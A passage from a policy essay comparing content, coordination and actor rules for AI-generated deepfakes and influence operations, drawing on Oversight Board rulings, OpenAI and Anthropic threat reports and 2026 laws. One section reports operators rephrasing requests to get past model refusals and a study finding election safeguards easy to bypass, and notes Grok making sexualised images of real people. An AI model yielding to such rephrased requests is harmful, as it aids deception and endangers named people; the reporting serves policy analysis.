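The other ruling that day involved a similar gap. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a fake video, posted on Facebook, that was based on a genuine news interview with a young volunteer for a women's health campaign. In the fake, she announces that she has been given an official health role, works out at a gym and gives advice on healthy eating while eating junk food. Meta's rule on unwanted manipulated imagery protects private adults but does not cover fabricated conduct, so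 Meta left the video up. The Board overturned this decision too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases. In the councillor's case, these included heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content.

The campaigner's video was not sexual, so a rule on intimate images could not have helped her. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* had already argued in the June case that impersonating someone without their consent is a separate harm that needs its own policy. Such a policy would have covered both women, but it would also cover a lot of political satire unless it made an exception.

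### Whether AI origin should be part of the test

Supporters of content rules disagree about whether AI-generated content needs its own rule. Fisher and colleagues think it does not. In the Haifa decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a separate Community Standard (a section of its rulebook) on AI-generated content. It would cover labels, users' duty to disclose AI use, and provenance, the record of where a file came from and how people edited it. The Board argued that these rules don't belong in a misinformation policy because many people use AI without intending to deceive anyone. Meta declined on 8 May 2026. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, called this a missed opportunity.

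The two positions are closer than they seem. Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, also wrote that speech should not be restricted merely because it is AI-generated, or even merely because it is misleading. The proposed standard would mainly govern what users are told about a post, and removal would still depend on harm. Fisher and colleagues commend labelling because viewers have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a camera recorded a scene or software generated it.

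AI origin would be a poor test for removal. The Oversight Board's earlier decision, *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, dealt with protest footage that someone had paired with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. Anyone with ordinary editing software can replace a soundtrack, yet the Board saw a significant potential to deceive people on a matter of public importance, much as it later did with the Haifa video. A rule that applied only to AI would treat the two videos differently. It would also depend on knowing that someone had used AI. When the Board decided the Haifa case, Meta could automatically label only still images and relied on users to disclose AI video. The Board recognised that a page posing as a news outlet would never have disclosed it.

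AI origin is more useful as evidence of harm. In the June case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta treat AI-made sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that the person had not consented. Meta replied in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) that this was not operationally feasible and might remove images that people had shared willingly, including AI images of themselves. The Board had acknowledged that this presumption would occasionally remove a consensual image, but considered the harm severe enough to justify the risk.

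However, the Board's reasoning applies equally to a fake made by hand, because the relevant fact is that somebody fabricated a sexual image of a real person. The Board came close to saying so when it repeated its request that Meta replace the word "photoshop" in a related rule with a general term for manipulated media. It also noted that AI origin can suggest that a sexual image depicts nobody, if the user discloses that AI made it and nothing connects it to a real person. Fisher and colleagues' principle therefore holds in this case, provided that the rule refers to fabrication rather than AI.

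The volume of AI material is a harder problem for their view. A reviewer of their paper worried that many individually harmless synthetic posts could together distort people's view of the world. Fisher and colleagues replied that human-made posts can do the same, so any duty to select posts responsibly should cover both. But some of the damage depends on how easily AI makes fakes. During the crises in Iran and Venezuela in 2026, people dismissed authentic footage as fabricated, which the Oversight Board linked to the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when the public no longer trusts any evidence. Judging posts one by one for harm does little about this. Reliable provenance records, which the Board wanted the separate standard to include, could help people verify genuine footage.

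Platforms could also use AI origin to help decide which reports human reviewers read first. The Oversight Board asked Meta to prioritise user reports of AI content (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). Users had reported the Haifa video, the sexualised video and the councillor video, but no human at Meta reviewed any of them before the Board stepped in. Prioritising reports of AI content would not change which posts may stay up, so a platform could do it and still judge every post by its harm.

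### Who judges truth, satire and context

Content rules require somebody to interpret posts, which coordination rules were meant to avoid. Satire is especially difficult to interpret. During Hungary's 2026 election campaign, a Facebook user posted an eight-second video, apparently AI-made, of the politician Péter Magyar raging about campaign robocalls. *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), by Meta, explains that the company left the video up without a label because it seemed meant to be funny and so was unlikely to seriously deceive people. Meta gave the same reason for not labelling the councillor video, which the Board's majority considered hate speech.

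In a comment on the Magyar case, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network called Meta's threshold for labels too high (EFCSN, 2026). It wanted a label wherever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. Under that standard, moderators would no longer have to decide whether a risk was "particularly high", but they would label more jokes.

Evidence about whether a post is deceptive is sometimes found outside the post. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026) concerned an AI video of a Buddhist monk who appeared to be taking part in the Walk for Peace, a real march in the United States. The caption asked for support and linked to a page selling subscriptions. A majority of the Board let the video stay, partly because the Facebook page described itself as an "AI narrator" and the subscription page called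 the project fictional and unofficial. They still thought the video needed an AI label. A minority would have removed it as deceptive, since viewers had to click away from the video to find these disclaimers and the monk spoke of the marchers as "we".

Defenders of content rules reply that platforms can confine them to defined harms, so that moderators have less to judge. A moderator who applies the rule on intimate images need not decide whether a picture is true or funny. Fisher and colleagues see almost no good reason to circulate an intimate deepfake, even a labeled one, and support a blanket ban. Legislatures have also passed laws against such images. Rules on falsehoods can define the harm much more narrowly. The Board has held that preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech, so it would have left the Haifa video up even though the video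 was plainly false.

Defining the harm makes moderators' work easier, but some hard judgements remain. Moderators cannot tell from an image whether its subject consented. Even "near nudity" was difficult to apply in the June case, where Meta said the woman's clothing would meet the definition in its policy on intimate images but not the narrower definition in two other policies. Experts told the Oversight Board that in some conservative communities a fake showing a fully clothed woman in public with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. A rule limited to nudity would miss that harm, and a broader rule would require moderators to understand local customs.

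Narrow definitions also don't cover most of case C. Few of the strangers' war clips are likely to lead directly to violence, so a platform that followed the Board's reasoning would leave most of them up. Some Board members in the Haifa case thought that a label was not enough during a war and that Meta should also recommend such videos less or show them to fewer people. But under Meta's current process, a human would have to review each of the thousands of clips before it could receive a "High Risk AI" label.

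## The case for rules that target actors and the tools they use

In case C, a platform that cannot review every war clip can still stop paying the people who post them. This is an actor rule, and the actor may be a government, a contractor, someone who keeps posting fakes or a page that earns money from views. Some proposals also put duties on the company whose AI tool made the material.

### Repeat offenders and payment

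Under a repeat-offender rule, a platform counts an account's confirmed violations and raises the penalty each time, typically from a warning to a temporary limit on posting and then to a ban. The Oversight Board asked for heavier penalties of this kind in the councillor's case. The platform doesn't need to know who the user is or whether he has accomplices, so the rule covers a person acting alone. But it does need to notice the violations. If it confirms one in ten of a user's harmful fakes and disables the account after the third confirmation, he will on average have posted 30 by then, while the man in case A does his damage with one.

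A payment rule suits case C better. A platform that shares advertising revenue with its users can set conditions for receiving it, as X did when it changed its revenue rules during the war in Iran. Because the posts stay up, the platform doesn't have to show that a clip is likely to lead to violence, as the Oversight Board's reasoning would require for removal. It also doesn't have to find a link between thousands of strangers, since each responds to the same loss of income.

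Cutting off platform revenue does little against operators who get their money elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that the French advertising agency behind some 70 fake news sites shifted its political stance according to who was paying, so a client's fee mattered more than any platform's revenue share. Governments can sometimes pursue that money. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* notes that the US Justice Department has used money-laundering statutes and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for American sanctions, against foreign bot operations. It also cites a study that recommends targeting the economics of manipulation instead of its content. The study's proposals include transparency duties for platforms and labels for automated accounts, which would raise operators' costs but not reduce their income.

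### How investigators attribute an operation

Attribution means working out who is behind an operation, and investigators can often answer that only in part. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta also found. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They told the model to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. An article on the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, the German nickname for that alliance of parties, so someone had probably machine-translated a Slavic text. OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. But a handful of real people in Israel also seemed to have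 represented the institute at conferences, and the company could not determine their connection to the operators.

Investigators may trace an operation only as far as a country, or to an organisation but not its client. In the French case, Anthropic connected the news sites because they shared one hosting deployment and their owner had registered the domains within ten weeks. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspected that the agency, LKM Company, had a customer with a stake in that conflict, but it could not confirm who had commissioned the work and found no evidence that a government had directed it. A rule aimed at contractors would therefore apply to this case even though a rule aimed at states would not.

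Once a platform has identified an actor, it can remove any new accounts that actor opens without waiting for fresh evidence of deception. In 2024 Meta banned Stoic, the company behind an Israeli operation, from all its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Repeated removals can weaken an operation. Platforms repeatedly took down accounts belonging to the Iranian outlet IUVM, and the FBI seized its web domains. In May 2024 OpenAI found accounts under the outlet's name on three social networks, with 10, 76 and 274 followers.

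### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that worked through seemingly independent researchers and journalists. In the operation OpenAI named "Dark Clark", Russian operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own original research. The operation as a whole mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

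The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for fake leaked documents and audio scripts, but this was a small part of the work. In one fake clip, released during protests in Bolivia, an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably ran the centre and were not just observing it, because their reports discussed wages, hiring and firing there. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a particular Russian agency, but it observed that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection, though the operators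 may have been researching a rival.

The operation spread furthest through a forged email. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. OpenAI therefore rated the operation 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had never disrupted an operation at that level.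 But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

In "Bogus Bylines", the operators of accounts that appeared to originate in Iran invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, in roughly a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. It thought the work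 looked like that of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

Meta's rule on coordination was not designed for an operation like this, in which each article reached an editor under one invented name and the outlets published it themselves. A content rule would also have been hard to apply, because an opinion about a war can be slanted without being false. Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The sample includes only operations that used OpenAI's models and were caught, but it suggests that rules against networks of fake accounts focus on one of the less effective methods.

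### What an AI company can see

A social network can show that accounts act together, but it usually cannot prove that their owners mean to deceive anyone. An AI company can sometimes see evidence of that intent in the instructions users give its model. Anthropic removed an account that a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used to write for a local radio station. The user told Claude to add pro-Russian and anti-French talking points to the stories and remove formatting that makes text look machine-written. The user also produced contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and asked whom to dismiss.

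Such material rarely reaches a social network. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes users, whom it tentatively places in China, who had ChatGPT edit their work reports as well as write comments on American technology policy. Anthropic found that an operation targeting Malaysian voters had built software to manage about a thousand fake X accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. An investigator looking at X would see only the views and have to work out whether they were genuine.

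The table compares the two operations with the Burke Institute and three that Anthropic exposed.

| Operation | Model used | Who ran it, as far as the company could tell | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | ChatGPT | Operators apparently in Russia | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | ChatGPT | Operators apparently in Iran, possibly a firm for hire | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| International Burke Institute | ChatGPT | Operators very probably in Russia | Low 3 |
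| Radio content in the Central African Republic | Claude | A Russian speaker linked to Politology | 4 |
| Fake local news sites | Claude | LKM Company, for an unknown client | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Claude | Operators linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company | 2 |

The operations with the highest ratings got their material into established media. Those that relied on their own websites and fake accounts were rated no higher than the bottom of 3, however much they published. Anthropic similarly found that operations had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed their material, by radio and television as well as online. A low rating does not prove an operation was harmless, because an AI company may shut it down before it has built an audience.

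Politology appears in investigations by both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic could attribute its case more firmly. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group, had tipped Anthropic off about the Bangui network and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. OpenAI's public evidence of a link to Politology came largely from what the operators had typed.

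AI companies lose track of material once a user copies it elsewhere. Anthropic could match one Claude-written item to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and another to a broadcast, but could not tell how much of the Russian state outlets' total output had passed through Claude. The Malaysian operators' own software recorded engagement in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify. Measuring spread takes data from social networks and search engines. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Clemson University researchers who followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches.

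Companies therefore have to combine what they know. In 2024, Microsoft reported some of the websites in an Iranian operation called Storm-2035. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) then identified the accounts writing articles and comments for the operation, and traced some of the comments to more than a dozen personas on X and one on Instagram. After OpenAI shared this information, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to Iran.

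### Refusing the request

An AI company can also decline to make the material. Suppose the man in case A asks an image tool to undress his colleague. The tool can refuse based only on what he asked for, however many accounts he has and whether or not anyone knows his name. A coordination rule would not apply unless a second account were involved, and a rule that depends on attribution would require an investigation that nobody is likely to open into an office worker. The refusal also comes before the harm, whereas a platform can remove a fake only after someone has posted it.

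A refusal is in effect a content rule that the provider applies before the content exists, so it works best when the request is obviously objectionable. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the company's models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The comments in case B would probably get through, because each is a reasonable remark about a tax. To stop them, the provider has to look at the whole account, see that one customer is writing as 40 different people, and ban that customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

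Models refuse most reliably when users make blunt requests. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test in which Anthropic asked its Mythos Preview model to run influence campaigns in two scenarios, each scored on 70 criteria. The fully trained version refused from the start and met almost none of the criteria. Real operators rephrase their requests when a model refuses. One user asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. When Claude refused, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The Malaysian operators negotiated milder wording and kept building. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) tested six popular models before the US midterm elections and found their election safeguards easy to bypass.

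A user refused by one provider can also try another, and providers do not all refuse the same requests. xAI's chatbot Grok, for example, made sexualised images of real people on request. The Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" resumed after the company exposed it in 2024, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that it was also making videos with other companies' tools. This ability to switch is the main argument for imposing a legal duty on every provider, as some legislatures have begun to do, instead of relying on the careful ones. Such a duty would also fall on fairly few companies, which makes it easier to enforce than a rule against everyone who might misuse their products.

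Such a duty would do more about fake nudes than about influence operations. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that an operation's main problem was getting its material in front of people in a credible way, and that AI did not solve it. Dark Clark solved it with a forged email and unwitting employees. If ChatGPT had refused every request for a fake, the operators would have lost a small part of their work. OpenAI did them more harm by reading the operators' reports and publishing what it found.

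### Objections to actor rules

Critics object that attribution is too slow and uncertain to base enforcement on. The Iranian operators published for more than a year before the October 2026 report, and OpenAI still could not say who employed them. Governments may also be less able to help. Jackson and Hendrix note that the United States may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. That would leave more of the work to companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the companies' main evidence, which is their users' prompts.

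However, a company can ban an account without fully establishing who is behind it. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so good evidence of location was enough to close the Dark Clark accounts. Facebook likewise removed a network in 2018 without being sure who ran it. Identifying the sponsor matters more for sanctions and prosecutions, which must name someone.

Rules about foreign actors are also easier to justify than rules about citizens. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that used invented Americans such as "Sue Williamson", who praised Russia on X. If a real American had posted the same opinions under a false name, the First Amendment would have broadly protected them as anonymous political speech. The Regulatory Review adds that domestic political speech enjoys the highest constitutional protection, and that American law deals with foreign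 operators case by case. But an actor rule limited to foreign states would miss case B if the operator lived in the country whose tax he was attacking.

A single organisation can also be part foreign and part domestic. The Social Research Center's Latin American staff did their research in good faith, and their readers may have found it useful. A platform that removed everything connected with the centre would silence them because of an employer they did not know they had. It could instead leave their work up and disclose who controlled the centre, but someone would first have to establish who that was.

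Bans and refusals don't work when no provider controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards, and no company will see the prompts. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* describes an operation that used locally deployed models, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Yet someone linked to the operation uploaded status reports to ChatGPT for editing, which helped to expose it. Hosted tools are evidently convenient enough that even a well-staffed operation will risk using them. A duty could also cover businesses that sell access to open-weight models, including "nudify" apps, but it could not cover a person who runs a model at home.

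A ban also stops things that nobody had reason to prevent. A suspended user cannot post about his family or his politics, although only his fakes broke the rules. Bans by AI companies are just as broad. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral as well as to draft doctrine for influence campaigns. Someone banned from an AI service can still speak in public, so the loss is usually smaller than with a ban from a large social network. Bans don't reliably end the activity either. Storm-2035 was using ChatGPT again in 2025, although OpenAI (2025) found that its typical posts got 150 to 350 views and no likes. For a first offence, a platform can suspend payments or limit posting for a fixed period, which harms an innocent user less if the platform is mistaken.

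## The case for a different test for each kind of harm

A content rule deals well with the fake nude in case A, and a coordination rule deals well with the 40 personas in case B. If a platform swaps the two rules, it misses both cases. Supporters of a fourth position conclude that nobody has to pick one test for all harms. François came close to this view in 2019 when she advised tackling actors, behaviour and content together. Fisher and colleagues also come close, since they leave fake engagement to separate rules.

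### Matching the test to the harm

Under this approach, each rule tests for whatever causes the harm. A content test applies when a single item injures someone, a coordination test when the harm is a false impression of how many people hold a view, and an actor test when the wrong is hidden sponsorship.

One way to apply the principle is to change a single fact about a case and see whether the harm remains. If every copy of the fake nude but one disappeared, the colleague would still suffer, so the harm comes from the image itself. If 40 different people had written the 40 comments about the tax, the same words would mislead nobody. The harm there is the false impression of how many people wrote them. The main problem with the Social Research Center, the front in the Dark Clark operation, was its hidden sponsor. The centre published a good deal of original research, and readers could have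 decided for themselves how far to trust it if the website had stated that Russian operators ran the centre.

The principle also suggests how a platform should respond. The platform would delete the nude. It would remove the 40 personas but leave alone any real user who repeated the personas' comments. It can disclose the research centre's sponsor and leave the staff's work up.

Many operations do more than one kind of harm, and only one of the tests has to be met for a platform to act. Dark Clark also put out the fake recording about the water supply in La Paz. A platform could remove such a recording as a danger to the public on the day it appeared, whereas tracing it to Russia might take months.

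### The four cases under three tests

In the table below, the coordination test applies whenever accounts act together, whether or not they are fake. The content test covers a short list of defined harms, such as intimate fakes and incitement to violence. The actor test covers hidden sponsors and repeat offenders.

| Case | Coordination test | Content test | Actor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one man posts a fake nude | Misses it | Catches it | Misses a first offence |
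| B: one operator runs 40 personas | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it only if there is a sponsor and somebody identifies them |
| C: thousands of strangers post AI war clips | Misses it, and may wrongly catch some strangers as a network | Catches the few clips likely to lead to violence, misses the rest | Misses it, apart from repeat offenders |
| D: 3,000 campaign members post at an agreed hour | Wrongly catches them | Rightly leaves them alone | Rightly leaves them alone if the campaign is open about its role |

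The actor test is unreliable in case B because the operator may have no sponsor. If he runs the personas because he himself dislikes the tax, he is deceiving readers only about how many people oppose it. If a client hired him, hiding the client is a further wrong, and a platform that discovered the payment could act on that alone.

In case C, the coordination test misses the flood as a whole because the strangers have no shared plan. But if many of them copy the same popular prompt, software may mistake some of them for a network. A broader content test, such as a ban on any false footage of a war, would catch far more of the clips, but it would also catch satire, video game scenes, and genuine footage that a moderator mistook for a fake.

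A simple remedy for the error in case D is to require false identities as well as coordination, as Meta's test does. That test would not catch the 3,000 members, but it may also miss people like the Phoenix teenagers if they post from real accounts and hide that someone is paying them. An actor test aimed at hidden payment would catch the teenagers and not the volunteers. A platform with both tests can therefore tell the two groups apart, as long as it learns about the payment.

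The table has no column for AI origin because AI made or drafted the material in all four cases. A rule based only on AI origin would therefore treat the campaign's volunteers like the man who posted the nude.

### What the laws in force look at

American, British and EU law already uses different tests for different harms. The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | In force since | Test | Does it cover a person acting alone? |
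|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act: crime of publishing intimate images | May 2025 | Content | Yes |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act: platforms' duty to remove them | 19 May 2026 | Content | Yes, the platform must delete the post |
| UK offences on intimate images | 2024 for sharing, 2026 for creating | Content | Yes |
| EU ban on AI tools that undress people | 2 December 2026 | Actor (the tool's provider or professional user) and content | Apparently not, if the use is private |
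| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI origin, plus content for labels | Only if the activity is professional |
| EU Digital Services Act: systemic risk | 2023 | Risk across a whole platform | Only as part of the total risk |
| EU definition of foreign information manipulation | A working definition that bans nothing | Coordination and effect | No |
| UK offence of foreign interference | December 2023 | Actor and deception | Yes, if they act for a foreign power or to benefit one |

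#### Intimate images

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime for "any person" to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning a realistic intimate image of an identifiable individual made by technical means. The definition names AI but also covers any other software, so an image made with ordinary editing tools counts too. If the subject is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher caused or intended harm by publishing it. Case A would probably meet every condition, and the man could go to prison for up to two years.

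The forgery must also be indistinguishable from an authentic image to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. A man who stamped "made with AI" across the picture might argue that nobody could mistake it for a photograph, even though the stamp would do little to reduce the harm to his colleague.

The U.S. Congress gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. They must now delete an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person depicted, or someone she has authorised, must sign the request. A worried friend, like the one who reported the Instagram video in the Oversight Board's June case, could not make a valid request without that authorisation.

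The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, in the week before the deadline. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's guidance, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests giving each request a number so that victims can track it. The Act also protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, so platforms risk more by leaving an image up than by deleting one by mistake.

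In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, has been an offence since January 2024, even if the sharer had no wish to cause harm. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such a fake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. The man in case A would break the second law before he posted anything.

The EU has concentrated on the tool. Euronews (2026) reports that the bloc had previously treated "nudification" mainly as a content issue and a violation of privacy and transparency. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A provider may no longer sell or offer a system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose image tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly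 get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. These measures can include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is much weaker against the person who asks for the picture. It prohibits use only by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So the man in case A appears to fall outside the ban, although the company whose app he used does not. His conduct is left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexually explicit deepfakes.

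Drafters also had to decide how much nudity counts. The EU ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexual acts, and its recitals expressly exclude partially nude images that show neither. The ban would therefore not apply to a tool that could make only videos like the one in the June case, where a clothed woman's underwear was briefly visible. The English sharing offence also covers images of people with only underwear over their private parts.

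#### AI labels

Article 50 of the AI Act uses AI origin to decide what must be disclosed, not what must be removed. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read. Those whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Deployers must tell viewers when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, which under the Act includes realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

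The European Commission dropped a plan to require labels on some deepfakes made by people acting alone. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 would have required a private person to label a deepfake of a local mayor shared on social media to criticise the mayor's policies, according to Conventus Law. heise online's *AI Transparency* described the draft as covering any privately made content that could influence political opinion. The Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and post on social media. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could still read the law differently.

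Someone who regularly gains an economic benefit from an activity is acting professionally, and so has to label deepfakes. In case C, a stranger who earns a steady income from war clips would have to label the clip, while one who posted it for fun would not. Living outside the EU does not exempt a poster who foresees that people in the EU will see the clip. The guidelines give posting on the globally accessible internet as an example.

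A viewer may not learn from the exempt clip that it is AI-generated. The AI tool must put a mark in the file, but the person who posts the file need not mention the mark. The AI Act does not make a platform responsible for other people's deepfakes either. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks and help users detect AI content.

Article 50 might also apply to case B, depending on how the operator works. An AI system that converses directly with people has to make clear that it is an AI, and the guidelines include bots on social networks. This duty falls on the system's provider, which could be the operator himself if he built the software. The duty does not apply if he reads each comment and posts it by hand, because people are then not conversing directly with a machine. Someone with one automated persona would have the same duty as someone with 40.

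#### Systemic risk and foreign interference

The systemic-risk duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) are unusual because they do not depend on any particular post, account or sponsor. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, public security, fundamental rights and other interests. They must consider how fake accounts and automated use add to those risks. The Act suggests labelling deepfakes as one way to reduce them. Goodwin says the new ban on undressing tools targets the creation of harmful content, while the DSA targets its distribution. The two overlap when a large platform has a built-in AI tool, as X does with Grok. In that case, the EU regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking the tool as well.

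The EU's diplomatic service uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for a pattern of behaviour that threatens political processes or values. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, but most of it is legal, and the people behind it need not work for a state. The definition does not depend on whether the posts are false. It would fit case B well if the operator were abroad. Officials use the term to report on operations and plan responses, so applying it to a post does not in itself make the post unlawful.

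British law goes further and makes foreign interference a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. One way to commit the offence is to make a misrepresentation that is intended to have a harmful effect, such as interfering with how people take part in politics. The offender can misrepresent his identity or present information misleadingly, even if the information is true. Forty invented taxpayers would count as a misrepresentation even if all of their comments were accurate. The offender must also act on behalf of a foreign power or intend to benefit one. Someone acting alone can therefore commit the offence if he intends to benefit a foreign power, but a British operator who only wants to oppose a British tax does not.

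### Platform measures against AI spam in 2026

Platforms have introduced rules based on AI origin, account behaviour, or both. In July 2026 TikTok announced that it would test better detection of accounts dedicated to posting AI-generated spam about politics and current events, financial advice, and medicine. ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026) reports that TikTok had by then labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated. With so many, AI origin alone can hardly be a sign of spam, so TikTok also considers the account and the topic.

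This behaviour test does not require coordination, so a single account can qualify even if its owner works alone and hides nothing about himself. An ordinary user who posts one AI-made video about vaccines should not qualify, because his account is not dedicated to such material.

Research on TikTok suggests why the company would want such a test. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-made content. Their 43,000 posts drew more than 4.5 billion views, or roughly 100,000 per post. The posts included fake medical advice, racist material and sexualised images of women with childlike features. Maldita.es (2026) found accounts that posted invented news scenes, such as massive pro-government marches in Spain and police in London arresting pro-Palestinian protesters. Some videos reached 4 million views. The owners seemed to want money more than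 political influence, and they could earn it through TikTok's payments to creators or by selling the accounts. A moderator can see an account's pattern more easily than they can check its videos individually, which would mean researching a different supposed event each time.

It is less clear who else the test will catch. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* pointed out that TikTok had not said which accounts qualify or what happens to them after detection. A clinic that used AI to animate accurate health advice would have an account dedicated to AI-generated medical content. Without a published definition, the clinic could not know whether TikTok would treat that account as spam.

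Other platforms have used milder penalties, mostly by showing AI material to fewer people. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in August Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its short-video feed. Videos that users edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible. YouTube was stricter. Earlier in the year, it closed 16 channels, with a combined 35 million subscribers, under a policy against mass-produced videos made from templates. Despite the article's title, the rules differ. Snapchat's depends on how much of a video AI made, while YouTube's concerns repetition and the lack of human creative input. Reddit, another of the seven platforms, has no site-wide rule and leaves the matter to volunteer moderators.

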